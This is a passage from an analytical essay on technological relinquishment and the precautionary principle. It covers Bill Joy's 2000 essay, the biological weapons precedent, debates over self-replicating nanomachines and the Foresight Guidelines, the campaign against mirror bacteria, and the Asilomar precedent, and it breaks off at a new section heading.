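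6. The only realistic course is relinquishment, which means not developing the technologies that are too dangerous and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy wanted to restrict research as well as products because a ban on selling something comes too late if an attacker needs only to know how to make it.

The claim that knowledge alone is enough is too strong for genetic engineering. Someone who wants to build a virus from a published sequence still needs the DNA, and usually has to order it from a company, so screening orders can help. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter from groups working on catastrophic biological risks, reports that heads of major AI companies and suppliers of synthetic DNA have signed an open letter asking the US Congress to make this screening mandatory.

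Joy also argued for relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives, so his conclusion depends on his having considered them all. He examined emigration from Earth and complete shields, but said little about partial defences or controls on supplies, which might lower the risk without removing it.

### The version of precaution behind the essay

Joy argued from the size of the possible loss, without appealing to the precautionary principle or to any law based on it. His reasoning still has the three parts that Neil Manson identified in every version of the principle: the damage is human extinction, the remedy is relinquishment, and some amount of evidence has to connect them.

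Joy was inconsistent about how much evidence that should be. He suggested in one passage that people should proceed with great caution if extinction was "a likely, or even possible, outcome" of their technology. In another, he wrote that society should reconsider open access to knowledge if it puts everyone "in clear danger of extinction". Almost any powerful line of research meets the first standard, but the second requires someone to demonstrate the danger. To support the higher standard, Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of survival. Both figures are personal judgements about the whole future, whereas someone deciding whether to relinquish a particular experiment would need an estimate of the risk from that experiment.

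The essay therefore amounts to a strong version of the precautionary principle, close to Manson's catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify precaution. In one respect it is stricter than the Wingspread Statement, which lets a company go ahead if it shows that its product is safe. Joy described no evidence that would let relinquished research resume, so his proposal is more like a permanent ban than a moratorium.

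Joy rejected shields because a precaution can itself be catastrophic, which is also Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle. Joy did not apply this reasoning to relinquishment, which could cause deaths by delaying cures or leaving people undefended against someone who continued the research.

### The biological weapons precedent

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the American decision to stop developing biological weapons, which President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 without requiring any other country to follow. As Joy explained the decision, the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States would be creating new threats to itself. Governments went on to ban biological weapons in a 1972 convention and chemical weapons in a 1993 one.

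Joy knew that somebody would have to check whether people were keeping such a promise. He thought this would be harder where forbidden work closely resembled legitimate work. Nuclear technology was comparatively easy to monitor, because its civilian and military uses were reasonably separate, bomb tests were conspicuous, and instruments could detect radioactivity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had no such division between uses. For example, a company designing a drug might use the same equipment and methods as someone designing a disease.

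Joy therefore proposed inspections like those under discussion for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would need new legal protection for their trade secrets before they would open their work to inspectors. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct similar to the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if doing so seriously harmed them personally. Joy admitted that these measures would reduce privacy and freedom of action and that people would resist them.

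The 1972 convention had no inspectors, which let the Soviet Union expand its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which outwardly made civilian drugs and vaccines. Soviet scientists developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

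Joy's essay does not mention the Soviet programme, although this history was public when he wrote it. His account of biological weapons even cites a lecture by Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist whose team had traced the Sverdlovsk deaths to the plant.

A country can be safer for giving up a weapon even if its rival cheats, so the Soviet violation does not show that Nixon was wrong. The United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons and would have gained little from matching the Soviet programme, and nobody could steal or copy a weapon that American scientists had never designed. But Joy needed relinquishment to prevent extinction, and one large violator could be enough to cause it if the threat copies itself. The precedent is therefore a much better argument for unilateral restraint than for expecting restraint to remove the danger.

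Nixon also gave up something of limited value when he renounced biological weapons. They were slow and hard to aim, so American commanders had little use for them, and biologists could continue to study disease. Joy wanted to restrict research that companies expected to be extremely profitable, which was a larger sacrifice than Nixon's decision, the example he cited.

The Soviet case supports Joy on one point, his emphasis on whistleblowers. Western governments learned most about the programme from insiders, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected in 1989. However, Pasechnik came forward about fifteen years after Biopreparat began.

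### How narrow should relinquishment be?

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangers were real and often defended him against critics who thought the technologies impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) disagreed with him about how much to give up. People could renounce all modern technology, as Kaczynski wanted, or a whole field such as nanotechnology, or only specified dangerous designs. Kurzweil supported only the last, "fine-grained" form. His main example was a rule proposed by the Foresight Institute against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment.

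Kurzweil rejected any broader ban for several reasons. Engineers in many industries were making things smaller for different purposes, so there was no single nanotechnology project to cancel. Cancer patients would lose treatments if governments stopped bioengineering. A broad ban would also drive the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise.

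Later events support Kurzweil's view that a broad ban would sacrifice useful technology. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 reach human cells inside fatty particles about 100 nanometres across. If governments had given up the whole field of nanotechnology in 2000, these vaccines might not have been developed, even though they have nothing to do with replicating machines.

Kurzweil's argument about underground research is less decisive, because it depends on how dangerous the remaining researchers are. Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster, for a total risk of about 2% a year. If a ban closes 19 of them and one continues in secret at the same risk, the total falls to 0.1%. The secret laboratory would have to be about 20 times as dangerous as before to cancel the benefit. A terrorist group could conceivably be that dangerous, but Kurzweil did not show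 that this was likely.

Joy's best answer to fine-grained relinquishment is that a narrow rule lets people learn everything except the final step. He warned that this step might not be as large and difficult as it was for the atomic bomb, and that a breakthrough in self-replication might come as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal. A ban on the finished device would then offer little protection. Joy and Kurzweil were closer than their public dispute suggested, since Joy asked people to give up only what was "too dangerous". But he did not say what counted as too dangerous, while Kurzweil at least named some designs to give up.

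Kurzweil also cited self-copying computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. He put the damage they had done at less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers and networks. Joy had already pointed out that uncontrolled copying in a network at worst disables machines, whereas a physical replicator could damage the living world. Kurzweil replied that people would respond much more intensely to a deadly threat. They probably would, but computer security has improved because its designers survived and studied thousands of attacks, and nobody could build up defences against a lethal replicator in that way.

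### Does delay prolong the danger?

The law professor Glenn Reynolds, a member of the Foresight Institute's board, thought Joy's remedy might increase the risk. He argued that dangerous uses of nanotechnology might have an advantage at first, but that people could probably contain them once the technology matured. Limits on research would slow the protective uses too, "thus actually lengthening the window of vulnerability" (quoted in Foresight Institute, *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*).

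The total risk depends on how long this period lasts and how dangerous each year of it is. If the annual risk is 1% and the period lasts 10 years, the chance of a disaster is just under 10%. Limits that halved the annual risk would raise that chance to about 14% if they extended the period to 30 years, but lower it to about 7% if they extended it to 15. Reynolds's objection therefore holds only if limits prolong the period by a larger factor than they reduce the annual risk.

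Joy could answer that the dangerous period begins only when someone can build the technology, which relinquishment is meant to prevent. He also doubted that defence would eventually win, because he thought destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones. There is some support for this in biology, where a laboratory can grow a known pathogen much faster than companies can develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

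Reynolds's second argument counters the point about never starting. In an article he co-wrote, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Nanowar*, he compared nanotechnology with cruder chemical and biological weapons. Researchers could work on it secretly, with small budgets and in buildings that are hard to identify, so some probably would. If so, the dangerous period would begin anyway, and law-abiding countries would enter it without defences.

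This is the most serious objection to Joy, and the Soviet programme supports it, but it is a better argument for continuing defensive research than for unrestricted development. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 but kept working on vaccines and protective equipment. Joy could accept the same arrangement wherever defensive work doesn't require building the dangerous thing first. Defensive work on molecular machines might require this, because an engineer could hardly test a defence against replicators without having some. The Foresight Institute's *Finding a rational approach to nanotech opportunities and dangers* reports Reynolds's conclusion that Joy might have done a service by drawing attention to the dangers and opportunities.

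### Would society adapt?

John Seely Brown, the director of the Xerox PARC research laboratory, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied to Joy in an essay that later became a chapter of *The Invisible Future*. They accepted that he was not a Luddite, but objected that he projected the technologies forward as if society would not change. Laws, markets, professional habits and protests shape a technology while people are still developing it, so the result seldom matches a forecast based on the technology alone.

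They also questioned whether the nanotechnology Joy feared was as close as he believed. Foresight Institute's *Xerox PARC's JSB on nanotechnology* quotes them as saying that the devices were possible in theory, but that nobody had described in detail how to get from laboratory simulations to practical systems.

The dispute over GM crops supports Brown and Duguid's argument. Joy described genetic engineering as already well advanced, with more than half the world's soybeans carrying genes from other forms of life. But by the time his essay appeared, shoppers and ministers had stopped new approvals in Europe. They had changed the course of a profitable technology within a few years without anyone having to give up genetics.

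Joy's strongest reply is that societies usually adapt after something has gone wrong. American regulators stopped approving crops for animal feed but not for food only after StarLink maize had turned up in taco shells. Learning that way was tolerable because the maize did little or no harm. Joy warned that if people tried everything else before acting wisely, a self-replicating threat might leave them no second chance. Brown and Duguid have a good case for any technology whose early failures are small. When the first failure could be irreversible, people have to act on a forecast, so its accuracy matters a great deal.

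Joy wanted established institutions to take up the discussion. He had raised the issues at two Aspen Institute events. He also proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences study them as an extension of its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. He thought Pugwash had started about 15 years too late for nuclear weapons and did not want to repeat the delay.

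### Joy's forecasts in 2026

Joy put dates on several of his expectations, so readers can now compare them with what happened.

| Joy's expectation in 2000 | Due | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular electronics matures and becomes enormously lucrative | About 2010 | Wrong. Chipmakers kept improving silicon instead |
| A breakthrough makes assemblers, programmable machines that build with molecules, possible | About 2020 | The date passed without one |
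| Computers become a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 | 2030 | Roughly on course, if specialised AI chips count |
| Computing power makes an intelligent robot possible | 2030 | Largely borne out for software, much less for robots |

A millionfold increase over 30 years means doubling about every 18 months, so Joy was extending the computer industry's existing trend. He expected molecular electronics to sustain the trend, but it continued for other reasons, including chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once.

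The failed forecasts matter for Joy's argument because he had changed his mind about nanotechnology when he heard that molecular electronics was practical. That news was premature at best, and Brown and Duguid were right to ask how simulations would lead to working machines. Nobody could build an assembler by 2026, so a ban on assemblers alone would have done little harm by then, but it would not have prevented any disaster either.

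Joy did much better on machine intelligence, the subject on which the Beliefnet columnist trusted him least. AI systems in 2026 write software, prove difficult theorems and carry out research tasks with little help. They are not the "robot species" that Joy feared, which would build evolved copies of itself. But a program can be copied without an assembler, by anyone with the file and enough hardware. Joy had considered copying inside computer networks mostly a nuisance and saw the graver danger in physical machines.

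### The campaign against mirror bacteria

The closest present-day equivalent to Joy's proposal concerns mirror bacteria. Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and according to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), evolution could not produce one, because that would require reversing all of an organism's molecules at once.

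Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria both recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium or stop it from spreading. For the same reason, most existing antibiotics would not work. The WHO thinks researchers could, with great difficulty, develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but probably could not protect every other species at risk.

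Some scientists first saw this isolation from ordinary life as an advantage. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the enthusiasm of George Church and Ed Regis, whose book *Regenesis* presented mirror life as a separate industrial biology that would not interact with the rest of nature. Church later signed the warning against mirror life.

Thirty-eight scientists published that warning in *Science* in December 2024, in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They published a 299-page technical report alongside it, according to The New York Times (2024). One of them, Kate Adamala, had herself worked towards creating mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The scientists wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in biological containment, "unless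 compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers".

This is a strong version of the precautionary principle, because the work must wait until someone shows that it is safe. Unlike Joy, the scientists stated what evidence would change their minds, so they were asking for a moratorium. Researchers can look for some of that evidence without creating a mirror organism, for example by testing how immune cells respond to large mirror proteins, which they can already make.

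Like Joy's, the call is concerned with self-replication and irreversible harm, but it is as narrow as Kurzweil would have wanted. Following it would also mean giving up little. The WHO finds few foreseeable benefits in mirror bacteria beyond satisfying curiosity. Their main use would be to make mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists may be able to make enough of these without bacteria.

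*The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* objects that the discussion has concentrated on risks, and it gives more space to possible benefits. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, former members of a US government biosecurity advisory board propose questions that researchers should answer before any experiment that poses a significant threat of harm. One is whether the work addresses a problem that people must solve to protect humanity from a significant threat. Based on the WHO's account of the benefits, creating mirror bacteria would not address such a problem.

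The restraint has held so far, in that no group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism, according to Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. The European Union, the United States and China all funded such projects in the past, some as recently as 2019. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for such work. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Nobody could have made mirror bacteria by 2026, so their absence is weak evidence that the campaign has succeeded.

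The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for a global forum to define "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible. GCBR Organization Updates lists British government commitments to identify and reduce the risks. It also describes a joint statement by the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association that mirror organisms "should never be created". That wording omits the exception for new evidence, which makes it a permanent ban rather than a moratorium.

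None of these documents is binding. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders. Other supporters consider voluntary restraint too weak. Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* warns that once the technology exists, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined attacker. Joy gave the same reason for acting before the knowledge spread.

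Scientists now have to decide how much of the research leading towards mirror bacteria to give up as well. Ireland describes two fields, one making mirror molecules for medicine and the other trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Both have legitimate aims, but someone could eventually combine their results. Some scientists want to stop short of making a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that assembles a cell's proteins. A working mirror ribosome could help laboratories produce mirror proteins for drugs, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Researchers would lose almost nothing at present by giving up mirror bacteria, but some of them want the mirror ribosome as a tool.

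## The Foresight Guidelines: safety rules for machines that did not exist

The Foresight Institute's Foresight Guidelines, first drafted in 1999, allowed developers to build molecular machines, but not machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Nobody could yet build either kind, so the drafters had only theory to work from. The institute wanted to give up only part of molecular nanotechnology, like the biologists who would give up mirror bacteria but keep the mirror ribosome.

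### How fast replicators could multiply

K. Eric Drexler described the danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined a replicator of a billion atoms floating in a bottle of chemicals and putting a million atoms in place every second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium takes. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reproduces the passage.

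A machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds would build 36 copies in ten hours. But each copy would also build copies, so the number of machines would double every 1,000 seconds and reach 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in the same ten hours.

Those 69 billion machines, if they consisted mostly of carbon, would weigh less than two milligrams in total. At the same rate of growth, their total mass would reach a tonne after about 18 hours, and after about 29 hours they would contain as much carbon as all life on Earth. In a bottle, the growth stops when the chemicals run out, but escaped replicators could feed on living matter and keep multiplying.

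### What would slow them down

In April 2000, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) gave the first detailed estimate of what would limit such growth. "Ecophagy" is Freitas's word for eating the living environment. He assumed a machine even smaller than Drexler's, made of about 70 million atoms and able to copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing held it back, its descendants could consume the living world in about two hours.

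Replicators released in one place and carried by the wind would need about a month to spread across the planet. An attacker could avoid this delay by releasing them in many places at once.

Energy and materials would also limit the machines. Rocks hold too little usable energy to power them, so living things would have to supply both the carbon and the fuel. Existing designs also used sulphur, which is scarce in living matter and in the Earth's crust. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a designer might find a way to use less.

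Freitas thought waste heat set the tightest limit on how fast replicators could convert living matter. He assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. If they worked too fast, the Earth's surface would get hot enough to boil water and burn the matter they fed on. To keep the average surface temperature at or below 27°C, they would have to slow down once they had converted 0.001% of living matter, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months. To keep the warming to about 4°C, near what Freitas took to be the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months.

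Infrared satellites would therefore detect fast replicators. Slower ones might escape notice from space, but they would take many years, and plants would regrow some of what the replicators consumed. Freitas concluded that people would have time to respond.

That conclusion depends heavily on how much heat the process is assumed to release. Drexler thought that a highly refined process might release only a thousandth as much, in which case the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling any water. No known design came close to that, but nobody forecasting future machines can rule it out.

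Freitas's own "grey dust" scenario leaves much less time to respond. Airborne replicators that run on sunlight and carbon dioxide would block 1% of the sunlight after 1.85 days, and nearly all of it about three and a half hours later. Freitas suggested that better dust monitors could find them sooner, and that defensive machines could sweep them from the air with fine nets, using 88 kilograms of equipment at each of a million sites. These machines were as hypothetical as the replicators, and somebody would have to invent, build and store them beforehand.

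He considered grey goo very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would take years of deliberate effort. He worried more about a deliberate attack. Hostile replicators could multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start destroying, so defenders would need constant surveillance to catch them while they were still multiplying.

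In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a post to an internet mailing list, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been about generalities. Another contributor replied, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, that armies would first use molecular manufacturing to build better jet fighters and large numbers of nuclear weapons. The contributor added that even if Freitas was right in every detail, people might not survive long enough to face replicators. This is a fair criticism of any nanotechnology safety policy that concentrates on grey goo.

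Despite his results, Freitas called for satellite monitoring, long-term research on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves. The moratorium would still allow computer simulations. He did not say what would end it, so he was in effect proposing a narrow ban.

### From Monterey to a public document

The Foresight Institute's members had discussed safety rules for more than a decade before twelve people met in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999 to write some. The twelve included Drexler, Merkle and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. The group was still debating whether its draft was ready for wide publication when *Wired* printed Bill Joy's essay in April 2000.

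Joy's essay made the subject public, and the Foresight Institute invited him to a workshop session on the draft guidelines that May. The institute also asked members to read Freitas's analysis before their gathering, according to its *Thinking about nanotech accidents*. In June it released the first public version of the guidelines. Its announcement, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), presented them as the start of an open discussion and said that full development of the technology was still decades away.

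Joy suggested at the session that developers should have to carry insurance. Compulsory insurance can work as a form of regulation, because an insurer charges more for a dangerous design and may refuse to cover it. The published text suggested only that developers who certified their compliance could receive discounts on their policies, and it did not require anyone to buy one. Neither arrangement suits the worst case, because no insurer could pay for the destruction of the living world.

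### How the safeguards would work

The central rule in the Foresight Institute's June 2000 text is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Most of the other technical rules are ways to prevent such replication or to limit the damage if it happens.

| Safeguard | How it works | Failure it prevents | Would it stop deliberate misuse? |
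|---|---|---|---|
| No replication in nature | Designers make copying possible only under artificial conditions | An escaped machine multiplies outdoors | No. It binds only designers who accept it |
| Artificial "vitamins" | The machine needs a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature | Escaped machines keep copying after their supply runs out | Only until someone supplies the ingredient or designs a machine that does without it |
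| Broadcast control | The machine has no full set of instructions and waits for signals from outside | A machine out of range goes on working | Only until someone takes over the transmitter or adds a memory |
| Encrypted blueprint | Any copying error scrambles the whole set of instructions | Machines mutate and evolve | It hinders theft and tampering, but not someone who writes a new blueprint |
| Expiry date | The machine shuts down at a set time | Lost or forgotten machines stay active | No, if the attacker can remove the timer |
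| Audit trail | The system records what it copies | Machines spread without anyone being able to trace them | No, but it may help investigators find the source |

The encrypted blueprint, the least obvious of these, is meant to keep the machines from evolving. A bacterium with one changed letter in its DNA usually survives, and occasionally the change helps it. Evolution works by accumulating such small changes. With a suitable cipher, a single error in the encrypted instructions turns a large part of the decoded text into nonsense, so the machine cannot build a working copy that is only slightly different. Encryption does not protect against errors that occur after decoding or during construction.

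The physicist Freeman Dyson found encryption the most interesting idea in the document. Freitas and Merkle quote him asking whether living cells had evolved something similar to keep viruses from taking over their machinery. Dyson also thought the rules might be "a bit too cautious", but said developers could relax them with experience.

Designers can combine the safeguards, and with so many machines they would need to. If each of four safeguards fails independently in one machine in a thousand, all four fail together in one machine in a trillion. Drexler's replicator could produce 69 billion machines in ten hours, and the chance that all four safeguards would fail in at least one of them is about 7%.

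An attacker could remove all four safeguards at once, without waiting for that coincidence. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, Reynolds (2003) wrote that abuse was the real problem and that built-in protections would probably prevent accidents but only hinder abuse. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, the sixth draft of the guidelines, Jacobstein (2006) conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most such controls. The safeguards were therefore well suited to preventing an escape from a careless laboratory, which Freitas considered the less likely route to disaster.

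### Would a ban leave the field to violators?

The Foresight Guidelines argued against going further and banning the technology, on the grounds that a completely effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it. Reynolds made the same point about a ban that stopped 99.999% of research. He warned, as he had in reply to Joy, that law-abiding countries would then have no defences.

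The argument assumes that the few who evade a ban would get as far as the whole field would have. If inventing a replicator takes 100,000 person-years of skilled work, an open field of 10,000 researchers could finish in ten years. A 99.99% effective ban would leave one researcher, who would need 100,000 years. Even a government that secretly employed 500 people would need 200 years.

Research does not divide up so neatly, and a violator could use discoveries from neighbouring fields. The example still shows that a ban some people evade could delay a difficult invention for a very long time, though the delay would be much shorter if most of the necessary research had already been published. The 99.99% argument is therefore strong against a ban imposed late, or one that a large state breaks on the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but weak against an early ban that only a few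 people evade.

The Guidelines share a weakness with a ban, because even if 99.99% of developers followed voluntary safety rules, the remaining 0.01% could still build a replicator without safeguards. The Foresight Institute had to answer that everyone else would have developed defences by then. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* makes this explicit when it argues against relinquishment on the grounds that attempts to block the research will fail and will mostly slow down responsible groups working on defences. So the choice between rules and a ban depends less on the percentage of violators than on whether defences against replicators would work, which nobody knew.

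By 2006 the Foresight Institute had changed its position slightly. Jacobstein pointed out that limits on nuclear weapons had been partly effective for decades, although he attributed this to the scarcity of the raw materials. If partial control of nuclear weapons was worth having, an imperfect ban can be useful.

### Reynolds's three options

Reynolds compared three options: prohibiting the technology, keeping it within classified military programmes, and regulating it lightly while civilian research went on. He had taken part in the Monterey workshop, so he was defending rules he had helped to write.

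Reynolds's practical objections to prohibition are stronger than his objection about perfection. A law that banned only assemblers would leave researchers free to complete every step but the last, as Joy had also feared. A broader law would also cover much of chip-making and biotechnology. Inspectors would have trouble finding violators, because the main tools were computers and microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. Reynolds did allow that a moratorium on particular kinds of work might become appropriate later.

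Military secrecy would keep the technology out of some hands, but it could also obstruct civilian inventors. American law treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Reynolds describes a small company that applied for a patent, learned that its invention involved a secret nuclear process, and was barred from looking at its own work until its staff had security clearance. He also expected secret military machines to be less safe than civilian ones, because fewer people would find their faults, and he feared that officials might control access to medical treatments.

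That left light regulation, supported by professional ethics, licences for the riskiest work and built-in safety features. Reynolds warned that very strict rules can reduce protection. American workplace regulators, for instance, had to meet such demanding standards for each toxic substance that they had set rules for only ten. His main evidence for the lighter approach was the history of genetic engineering.

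### The Asilomar model and its anniversary

The Foresight Institute had cited the same precedent. In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared the bacteria might spread cancer. In 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on such experiments until researchers understood the hazards better.

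About 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, also on the Californian coast, in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They recommended physical barriers to keep organisms in the laboratory and biological barriers to prevent them from surviving outside it. Artificial "vitamins" apply the idea of biological barriers to machines. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into conditions for its grants. Many companies voluntarily submitted their experiments for review, and the NIH relaxed the rules as experience accumulated.

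Reynolds called this the most successful example of technology control in the century, because the industry grew and no epidemic followed. But he also wrote that the early fears had been overblown. If the experiments were never very dangerous, the absence of an epidemic is weak evidence that similar rules would contain something more dangerous.

Unlike the Foresight Institute, Berg and his colleagues already had the technique and could test how well weakened bacteria survived. They had also agreed to stop work until they had rules, and a funder could withdraw money from anyone who broke them. The institute had no such pause in place and no grants to withhold. Lewis (2009) wrote bluntly that no work in the next decade or so was waiting for guidelines on how to stop replicators escaping.

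In 2000, the year the Guidelines became public, many of the original Asilomar organisers met again for the 25th anniversary, joined this time by philosophers, historians, lawyers and government officials. According to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), the participants agreed that the 1975 model was no longer appropriate. Opinions on biotechnology had become too polarised for a consensus. The dispute over GM food had shown that promises of containment did not address people's ethical and commercial objections. Many scientists also now had financial interests in the work they would be regulating.

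Berg thought that Asilomar succeeded because it focused on plausible risks that technical experts could manage. Critics quoted by Blue and Hogan consider this narrow focus its main fault, because it let the people who stood to profit decide which questions the public could ask. Both views can be right, since experts are well placed to design containment but have no special authority to decide whether society should want the technology being contained.

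The doubts raised at the anniversary meeting applied fairly strongly to the Foresight Institute. Its workshop was small, and most participants wanted molecular nanotechnology to succeed. Zyvex, the first company to endorse the Guidelines, employed Freitas and Merkle, who had both worked on the text. Although they had good reason to take the danger seriously, they had little reason to consider giving up the technology.

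### Could anyone build an assembler?

Many chemists thought the machines covered by the Guidelines were impossible. The best-known spokesman for this view was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley argued that no machine could build things atom by atom. Controlling a chemical reaction means controlling many nearby atoms at once, and the mechanical fingers needed to do this would be too fat to fit, because they would be made of atoms themselves. They would also be too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

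Drexler answered in open letters, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed their exchange in December 2003. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that living cells build proteins from molecular parts without them, and that machines could likewise bring reactive molecules together in the right position. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his machines would work without water. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended, and accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-copying robots.

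Smalley's argument about fingers did not refute Drexler's actual proposal. Cells prove that molecular machines can build complicated things, but not that dry machines could make diamond-like materials, and Drexler had no laboratory demonstration of that. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would achieve.

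The dispute mattered a great deal for anyone deciding whether to pay for satellites and defensive machines, but less for the rule against replication in nature. That rule might prevent a catastrophe if Smalley was wrong, and following it would sacrifice nothing if he was right, since nobody could break it anyway.

### Factories instead of free-living replicators

In the 2004 paper *Safe exponential manufacturing*, Chris Phoenix and Drexler gave developers another reason to accept the rule by arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. A factory could instead contain many specialised machines, each fixed in place and doing one job. The smallest would make simple parts, and larger ones would join these into bigger parts and eventually a finished product.

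Such a factory could also make the parts for a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially. But no single machine would carry both its own blueprint and the means to gather materials and build with them. Jacobstein compared a machine taken out of the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. The paper's announcement, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), describes Drexler as acknowledging that self-replicating machines were not vital to large-scale molecular manufacturing.

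If Phoenix and Drexler were right, companies would have no commercial reason to build the most dangerous kind of machine, and banning it would sacrifice very little. The remaining danger would come from people who wanted a replicator as a weapon, or who used an ordinary molecular factory to make other weapons cheaply. Jacobstein accepted both points in the 2006 draft and wrote that the main risk of the factories would come from what people made with them.

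### Scorecards without an examiner

Jacobstein rewrote the Guidelines in 2004 to take account of the new paper. The Foresight Institute published this fourth version as three scorecards, for professionals, companies and governments. Users gave themselves 0 to 5 points for each rule, such as not using self-replicating machines, and a company could score at most 40. Nobody checked the scores, and the introduction said that precise scoring was not necessary.

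The 2006 draft kept the scorecards and separated three subjects that the public often confused: nanomaterials already on sale, future molecular factories, and replicators. Martine Rothblatt, an American lawyer and entrepreneur, complained that year that nearly half the rules still concerned self-replication, although the drafters considered it unnecessary and unlikely. Lewis, who quotes the complaint, agreed that this distracted from more important problems. The emphasis on self-replication is easier to defend as precaution than as part of a general safety code for nanotechnology, since even an unlikely event can deserve many rules if it could destroy the living world.

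The drafters also had trouble excluding replicators from their own plans. Kurzweil thought that any defence fast enough to stop hostile replicators would itself have to replicate. Jacobstein's draft therefore allowed replicators that depended on outside control, but acknowledged that an attacker might turn such a defence against the people it protected. Joy had rejected Drexler's planetary shield for much the same reason.

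The Guidelines never became binding. Zyvex publicly endorsed them in 2000. Its chief executive, Jim Von Ehr, wanted funding agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge of compliance before paying for advanced work, but none is known to have done so. Jacobstein wrote in 2006 that discussing long-term risks and possible regulation had made it hard to win acceptance, and that the rules would have to become more specific before they could support a law.

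The Guidelines came closest to becoming law in May 2003, when the House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill with a clause based partly on them. The clause called for a study of whether the country needed safety standards for self-replicating machines, their release into nature and the encryption of their instructions. The final act, signed that December, kept a study of these questions and added one on whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible. Reynolds worried that officials might read the second request too narrowly, since laboratories had already demonstrated self-assembling devices. Neither study required developers to follow any rules.

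## The campaign to halt nanomaterials and the Royal Society's answer

Companies were already selling nanomaterials in sunscreen, tennis rackets and car fuel lines while the Foresight Institute was writing rules for machines that nobody could then build. In 2002 the ETC Group, a campaign group in Winnipeg, Canada, asked governments to halt commercial production of new nanomaterials. The British government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in response to the resulting controversy.

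### How the demands changed

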